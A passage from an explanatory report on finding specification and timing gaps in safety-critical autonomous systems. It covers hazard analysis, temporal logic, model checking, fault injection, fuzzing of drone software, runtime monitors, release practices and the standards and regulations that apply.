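| 25 ms | Stop arrives and has no effect, because the robot isn't moving |
| 200 ms | Resume arrives, and the arm starts while the technician walks towards it |

The controller satisfied the "since" formula, which covers when it sends Resume but not when the robot receives it. A model with only the longest delays would not reveal this danger, because it arises when a fast Stop overtakes a slow Resume.

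Numbering the commands works better than setting an age limit on Resume. The robot then ignores any command with a lower number than one it has already received. With an age limit, the robot would have to reject any Resume older than about 5 ms, because Stop could arrive just over 5 ms after Resume was sent if the curtain and controller reacted almost at once. But every Resume takes at least that long to arrive.

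A clock has infinitely many possible values, but the checker can group them. If the model compares a clock only with 5 and 200 ms, six cases matter: 0, between 0 and 5, exactly 5, between 5 and 200, exactly 200, and above 200. With several clocks, the checker must also track how they relate to one another, and the number of cases grows quickly.

### Contracts between parts

Large machines come from many teams, perhaps none of which has a model of the whole. Assume-guarantee contracts divide the work by giving each part an assumption about what it will receive and a guarantee of what it will do if that assumption holds. Engineers then check that the other parts' guarantees, together with known facts about the surroundings, support each assumption.

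For the lander, the contracts might have been:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | They unfold at about 1,500 metres | Below 40 metres, a sensor reports touchdown only if its foot is on the ground |
| Software, version A | A sensor never reports touchdown twice in a row in the air | The engines run until a foot is on the ground |
| Software, version B | Below 40 metres, a sensor never reports touchdown twice in a row in the air | The engines run until a foot is on the ground |

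The legs' guarantee supports version B's assumption but not version A's, because it doesn't cover readings above 40 metres. An engineer could have found the mismatch by comparing two lines of text. This wouldn't have required the mechanical engineers to understand the touchdown program or the programmers to hear about the leg test in a meeting. Given how often Lutz traced interface faults to communication between teams, this may be the greatest practical benefit of contracts.

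Contracts can fail if they depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two robot arms share a work area, and each must stay out if the other stays out. If both enter at the same moment, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. The circular contracts become sound if each arm must stay out at any step as long as the other has stayed out at all *earlier* steps. If both start outside, both must stay out at the next step, and so on.

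*Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models* names two obstacles to wider use of formal methods. Many systems engineers have no training in them, and most existing applications did not address how to join parts from different organisations.

### From hazard analysis to statecharts

The context tables in an STPA already have much of the structure of a formula. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, give rules for translating each type of unsafe control action into temporal logic. If giving a command in a certain context is hazardous, the formula is:

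always (context → not command)

"Not giving the command is hazardous" is harder, because it has two meanings. The controller may have to give the command at every step while the context lasts, as with braking in the robot cell, or at least once before the context ends, as with Resume.

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had published an earlier set of rules, and Petzold and von Hanxleden found several of them faulty. For a command that must not come too late, the earlier formula was:

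always ((context → command) and not (context until command))

Petzold and von Hanxleden give traces in which the command comes on time and the formula is still false. In fact, no run in which the context occurs can satisfy the formula. The left half requires the command as soon as the context holds, but if the command comes at that step, "context until command" is true, so the right half fails. A realizability check would have revealed this.

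Their own formula requires the command in the same step in which the context begins. This is clear, but the formula counts program steps, not milliseconds, so a 30 ms limit needs extra work. Their rule for "too early" forbids the command only in the last step before the context begins. If the context is "the cell is empty", the rule would allow a Resume sent two steps before the technician is out. The analyst can catch this with a separate entry, "Resume given while a person is inside", which the simple rule above covers.

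Petzold and von Hanxleden generate a statechart from these formulas, so developers start from a model that already satisfies them. A statechart is a diagram of states and transitions that can contain smaller diagrams and parts that run in parallel. The method assumes that no two constraints conflict, so people would have to settle a case like the school bus beforehand. Analysts also have to list desired control actions, which an ordinary STPA doesn't require, because a controller that does nothing would satisfy many of the safety formulas. Petzold and von Hanxleden describe the result as a good foundation that isn't necessarily complete.

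### Larger models and the errors they revealed

In *Safety Analysis of the Steam Boiler in SCCharts*, a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, Hamann (2024) tried STPA software and statecharts on a bigger system. The boiler has four pumps, four pump controllers, a valve, and devices that measure water and steam. Its program has five modes, including one for running the boiler on an estimated water level after the water sensor fails. Hamann concluded that the tools could handle a system of this size, but demonstrated the logical checking on a small example.

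A rough count shows why size is a problem. Suppose each of the four pumps can be on or off and working or broken. Each of the four pump controllers and two measuring devices can be working or broken, and the valve can be open or shut. With five modes, that makes 4⁴ × 2⁴ × 2² × 2 × 5 = 163,840 combinations. If the model also includes the water level as one of 1,000 values, there are about 164 million.

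Engineers keep such models manageable by grouping values. The boiler's specification has two limits for normal operation and two beyond which the boiler could suffer serious damage, so five ranges of water level may be enough. The total is then 819,200. But a model with five ranges doesn't show how long the water takes to cross one. The checker may report a jump from normal to dangerous that the real boiler could never make, and someone then has to recognise it as a false alarm.

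The best evidence that model checking finds real errors comes from an older paper, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues. It describes how NASA checked Remote Agent, a program designed to run a deep-space probe without help from the ground. The model checker SPIN found five errors in how parallel parts of the program interacted, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The work took a lot of manual modelling. When Remote Agent flew in 1999, it halted because two of its parts were each waiting for the other. The fault was in code that the original check had not covered.

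Other trials use planted errors. For *Formal verification of space systems designed with TASTE* (2021), engineers modelled part of a re-entry vehicle's flap control and a simplified rover that drives, collects samples and takes pictures. They then put errors into the designs to see whether the checker would report them. This is a sensible test of the checker but a weaker test of the whole method, because engineers who plant an error already know which property it should break.

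### Language models as translators

A language model can turn an English requirement into temporal logic in seconds, which removes much of the labour that has kept engineers from using formal methods. But a grammatically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues were specialists, yet they wrote a rule for late commands that was impossible to satisfy.

Engineers can examine a translation by asking the model for several versions of the same requirement and using the checker to find a trace that satisfies one version but breaks another. For the lander's sentence, this would produce something like the six-step table above. A mechanical engineer who has never read a formula could look at step 4 and decide whether the engines should stop there.

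The method cannot find a mistake that all the versions share. Every translation of "resume when nobody is inside" might use the signal curtain_clear, because it is the only one that seems to fit. The versions would then agree, and the checker would have no trace to show. The same risk arises if one model writes both the formula and the program from the same English sentence, since a misreading would appear in both and the proof would succeed. It is safer to have someone who knows the equipment first describe a few situations, including what each sensor reads and what the machine should do, and then check every formula against them.

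## Testing, monitoring and rules for release

A test written from a requirement can check only what is in the requirement. The robot cell's original rules were to stop when someone breaks the light curtain, and to resume when the curtain is clear and parts are waiting. A tester would step into the curtain, see the robot stop, step back out and see it resume. Both rules pass, and the team can truthfully report that its tests cover every requirement. If the tester stepped forward instead, the curtain would also clear and the robot would resume with the tester beside it, but neither rule gives a tester reason to try that.

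To find such gaps, testers can disturb the signals between programs or change the moment at which events happen.

### Disturbing the messages

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a machine copes. In ROS 2, testers can do this without changing the programs under test. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) and *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which concerns racing cars, use much the same arrangement:

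1. Testers redirect a sensor's messages to a topic with a new name.
2. An extra node subscribes to the new topic and republishes each message under the old name.
3. A settings file specifies which messages the node disturbs, and how.

The node can hold a message back, discard it or alter it. It could also publish a message twice, or keep one until the next has gone through. In the robot cell, which now has a reset button, each of these timing faults tests a different assumption:

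| Fault | Test | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold Stop for 200 ms | A person walks 320 mm further towards the moving arm |
| Drop | Discard one "curtain broken" message | If the curtain reports only changes, the robot never stops |
| Repeat | Send an old Reset again while a technician is inside | The controller treats it as a new press and restarts the robot |
| Reorder | Hold Resume until Stop has passed | The arm starts after someone has walked in |

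The repeated Reset defeats the rule from the hazard analysis, but numbering the Reset messages would let the controller ignore the duplicate.

A message with valid content can still cause a failure if it arrives late. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fed Autoware genuine lidar data after a delay, and the simulated car lost track of its position, left its lane and hit kerbs.

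Two studies measured how much delay a simulated car can tolerate. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed every driving command while the car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings. Over 660 routes at each delay, the car successfully completed 52 per cent at 100 ms but under 1 per cent at 1,000 ms. Its driving score was a third lower at 500 ms than at 100 ms. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance at a much shorter delay. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the cars completed at least 92 per cent of their routes. At 200 ms they completed at most 8 per cent, and between 83 and 100 per cent of runs ended in collisions. These percentages are close to multiples of one twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen runs per setting. The studies used different driving models and routes,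 so their figures don't give a general limit, and engineers have to measure the limit for their own vehicle.

Testing with only a constant delay is also incomplete. *ADPerf* (2025), which stress-tests obstacle detection in Autoware and a similar system called Apollo, warns that slow detection can delay the programs that depend on it. If crowded streets slow detection, the delay will be longest where there are the most obstacles.

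Some simulators hide delay by stopping the simulated clock while a program calculates, so a calculation that takes 80 ms on the vehicle takes no time in the test. *RSLCPP* (2026) describes this problem and addresses it by holding each result for a set time before publishing it. Other simulations run differently each time. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) makes them repeatable by fixing when each program reads its inputs and publishes its outputs. A tester can then reproduce a failure, but a single fixed schedule covers only one order of events. It's better to change the schedule deliberately between runs and record each schedule used.

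### Changing the moment of an event

Fuzzing means running a program many times on automatically varied inputs. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, used it on Drone Response, a system for search-and-rescue drones, and varied the timing of events as well as their type:

1. The fuzzer selects a state, such as taking off, an event, such as the pilot switching to manual control, and a range of delays.
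2. A simulated flight begins. When the drone first reaches the selected state, a timer starts.
3. After a random delay within the range, the fuzzer triggers the event.
4. A decision tree classifies the run as passed, failed or invalid. A run is invalid if, for example, the drone had already left the selected state.
5. The fuzzer groups similar failures, repeats each kind with small variations and draws a fault tree of the conditions that cause it.

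One failure occurred when the pilot tried to take manual control during takeoff. Chambers and colleagues ran 20 flights for each range of delays:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Flights in which the drone ignored it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The drone starts takeoff in one mode and then changes to another, and it ignored the command only in the first mode. If the delays were spread evenly and the mode always changed at the same moment, the change came about 1 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.6 seconds after the timer started. A test with a single delay of six seconds would have passed every time.

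The fuzzer ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours. The analysis reduced the 77 failures to 11 distinct cases. The system's lead architect judged eight to be genuine and traced the other three to mistakes in the decision tree. In 18 months of further work on the same code, the developers, who had not seen the results, found only one of the eight, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

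The team then tested six of the eight faults on a real drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and flying to an old target position, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur involved geofences, which are virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross, and the simulator probably modelled these badly.

In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots. One agent reads the autopilot's code and proposes a flaw, another writes and runs a simulated flight to trigger it, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

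| | Chambers and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 11,160 simulated flights | 193 of 428 proposed flaws |
| Reported by the software | 11 failure cases | 147 flaws |
| Confirmed by experts | 8 | 105, after merging duplicates |
| Reproduced on a real drone | 4 of 6 tried | Simulation only |

Most of the 235 proposals that the agents did not test required hardware such as cameras or grippers. Of the 105 confirmed flaws, 29 arose because programs held conflicting information about the drone's state. In one, an operator orders a pause and the display changes to "Hold", but the drone keeps flying to its next waypoint because the navigation program is still using the old target. Two experts checked the results, and confirmation from the autopilots' developers would strengthen them. The log-checking agent recognised only 19 of 25 logs from confirmed flaws, so some of the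 46 proposals it had rejected earlier may have been correct.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

These methods need a test oracle, a set of rules that determines whether a run has passed. An oracle is a set of requirements, so it can have gaps too. The oracle for Drone Response took about six hours to write and another hour or two to correct. Its rules are broader than ordinary requirements. For example, a drone must obey a change of mode in any state that allows the change, so the fuzzer can apply the rule to combinations that no requirement mentions.

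Chambers and colleagues found a missing requirement this way. During takeoff, the drone ignored an order to return to its launch point. The developers had never specified what it should do in that case, and the team concluded that it should land.

Liang and colleagues have the language model write a separate oracle for each proposed flaw. This removes most of the manual work, but the model may misinterpret what a command is supposed to do. The experts rejected 40 of the 147 reports, partly because of such errors.

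Testers can avoid part of the problem by comparing runs. If a drone ignores a pilot's command after 3.5 seconds but obeys the same command after 3.7, someone should explain the difference, even if no requirement covers it. The comparison won't reveal a fault that affects both runs equally.

### Monitors that check assumptions

Testing ends before release, but an assumption can become false years later. A runtime monitor checks such assumptions while the machine is running. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) mentions one such tool, TILDE, which tracks how fresh each message is and detects missed deadlines.

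Suppose a car's controller assumes that each reading it uses is under 200 ms old. The monitor subtracts the reading's time stamp from the current time and compares the result with a limit. The stamp must show when the sensor took the measurement. If each program replaced it with the time it passed the message on, old data would look new. The monitor also needs its own timer, because a monitor that runs only when a message arrives can't detect that a sensor has stopped sending. The limit must be below 200 ms to allow for the time between checks and for clock differences. If the monitor runs every 20 ms and the clocks can differ by 5 ms, it should reject any reading that appears more than 175 ms old.

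Monitors can also check assumptions about the machine's surroundings and behaviour. The distance between the light curtain and the robot depends on the arm stopping within 350 ms. A monitor could time every ordinary stop and report if the arm takes 500 ms with a heavy part, before anyone walks in. Another could check that the drone slows down after changing to "Hold". But someone has to think of each assumption first, so monitors don't replace a search for unlisted ones.

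When a monitor trips, the machine's response should not depend on the information that has become unreliable. If a reading is too old, the car can often respond by slowing down. If it may travel no more than 3 metres on one reading, its speed must not exceed 3 metres divided by the age of the reading. That allows 15 m/s at 200 ms, 10 m/s at 300 ms and 5 m/s at 600 ms. But the car needs time to slow down, so the monitor should trip before the reading reaches the age limit for the car's current speed.

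Steering around an obstacle can work better than braking. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports simulations of 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction. Compared with emergency braking alone, evasive steering reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 km/h, and it avoided 81 per cent of collisions. But a car must locate free space before it can steer into it, and it may be unable to do so if the monitor tripped because the lidar data was old.

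A fallback also relies on assumptions that can fail, as two flaws in PX4 show. A drone that enters a no-fly zone tries to back out, but in a narrow corridor it can back into another zone, which sends it forward again, and it can keep moving back and forth. A "return home" command can also send a drone into a no-fly zone, because PX4 doesn't reliably check a new home position against the zones. The specification for a fallback therefore needs to state what the machine does if the fallback itself trips a monitor.

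False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour day. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car has about three a day. If a dangerously old reading occurs once in 100 days, there will be nearly 290 false alarms for each real one. Staff would soon learn to ignore them, and if each alarm made the car brake hard, the monitor could cause more crashes than it prevented. Matching the response to the evidence helps, for example by easing off when a reading is 150 ms old and braking firmly only at 175 ms.

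Monitors that check a specific assumption probably raise fewer false alarms than those that look for anything unusual. When Liang and colleagues told their log-checking agent which flaw to look for, it wrongly flagged three of 25 harmless flights. Without that information, it flagged 11. An older detector that learned normal patterns of movement flagged 15 of the harmless flights and found only four of the 25 real flaws. These were recorded flights, so the comparison doesn't measure how an alarm affects a flight in progress.

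### When the software changes

A new release can make an old assumption false without touching the program that relies on it. Engineers can look for such effects in three steps:

1. Record each assumption together with the signals and response times it depends on.
2. When a program changes, trace everything that uses its output, directly or through other programs.
3. Repeat the tests for every assumption that the trace reaches.

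In the earlier example, the car's four programs take up to 395 ms to act on camera data, which would just meet a limit of 400 ms. Suppose a new object detector is more accurate but needs 95 ms instead of 80. The maximum total rises to 410 ms, so the release exceeds the limit even though the planner and brake controller are unchanged.

Software can do some of the tracing. Liang and colleagues built a database that follows each command through the autopilot's code, including messages that programs exchange through topics. In a trial on five groups of commands, their agent proposed 28 possible flaws in PX4 with the database and 17 without it. In ArduPilot, where programs mostly call one another directly, the database made almost no difference (23 against 22).

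The code doesn't contain every connection. One program in PX4 publishes a target, the motors move the drone, and the measured position changes. The target affects the measured position through the drone's physical motion, so a tool that follows only the code will miss the link. Programs that share a processor can also delay one another without exchanging any data.

Before a full release, a company can try the new software in several ways:

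| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded drives | Different decisions from the same sensor data | What would have followed from a different decision |
| Silent trial, in which the new software runs in the car but doesn't control it | Decisions in new situations, and computing times on the car's own hardware | Situations that only the new software's driving would create |
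| Staged release to a few cars | How the new software drives and how people react to it | Rare events, and conditions that don't occur during the trial |

If the new software brakes half a second earlier than the old, a replay shows the earlier decision, but the recorded images still show what happened when the car braked later. A replay on a fast office computer is also a poor measure of delay in the car. In a silent trial, the new software shares the car's processor with the old, so either may run more slowly than it would alone.

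A staged release takes time to reveal rare faults. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million miles, cars with the new software must drive about three million miles. If a fleet covers two million miles a week and 5 per cent of its cars have the software, that takes 30 weeks. A trial during the summer holidays would also include few encounters with school buses, the situation that exposed the conflict in Waymo's August 2025 release.

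Counting dangerous conditions can reveal a problem sooner than counting incidents. A silent trial could record every moment when one rule requires the car to stay where it is and another requires it to move. Each such conflict is a warning, even if the old software is driving and nothing happens.

### What standards and laws ask for

Several standards and laws cover hazards that arise without a broken part, but they differ in force and in how specific they are.

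| Document | Date | Force | Timing and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | Published 2022 | Voluntary | Requires analysis of hazards without faults, but leaves the method open |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 | Voluntary | Requires a safety case, but sets no particular timing test |
| SAE J3187, STPA | First published 2022 | Recommended practice | Recommends a method that covers early, late and misordered commands |
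| ISO 10218, industrial robots | New edition 2025 | Voluntary | Requires attention to stopping times and protective distances |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted 2023, with an application date of 20 January 2027 | Law | Requires a risk assessment and safe control logic, but names no method |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | Voted on in June 2026, expected to take effect in January 2027 | Binding in countries that apply it | Relies mainly on a safety case, company procedures and monitoring in use |

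None of these makes STPA compulsory. A voluntary standard can still matter if a customer requires it in a contract or a court treats following it as a sign of reasonable care.

ISO 21448 comes closest to the idea of a specification gap. It sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour (Yang, Di and colleagues, *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*). Engineers must reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Yang and colleagues use STPA for this on a motorway driving system. Their list of unsafe control actions includes steering or speed commands that come too early, too late or out of order in an "unplanned situation". This covers timing, but "unplanned situation" is too vague for a programmer to know which situation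 to handle.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. If the argument depends on readings being less than 200 ms old, the manufacturer has to show why they will be that recent. A safety case is more flexible than a fixed test, but a reviewer can overlook the same false assumption the author did.

ISO 10218 is more concrete because the dangers of industrial robots are better known. To comply, an engineer must at least consider how long the arm takes to stop. The Machinery Regulation is broader and also covers software changes. Someone who substantially modifies a machine after its sale, including by digital means, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

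The UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts their number at 62, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. That seems unlikely, because more than half of them voted on the draft in June, all in favour.

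According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the UN rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in use. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must undergo audits of their safety management and show that their simulations are credible. The European Union already requires similar documents from makers of fully automated vehicles. Fixed tests have the same gaps as the regulator's requirements. This approach avoids that weakness, but its result depends on how well the manufacturer searches for gaps and how critically the authorities review the safety case.

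The United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation No. 185. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on a parallel set of UN rules, partly to decide how they might relate to future American ones.

China has issued its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if a person fails to take over when required, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or stop in its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. Moving to the roadside is appropriate when a sensor is failing, but not when a pedestrian is under the car, as in the Cruise crash.
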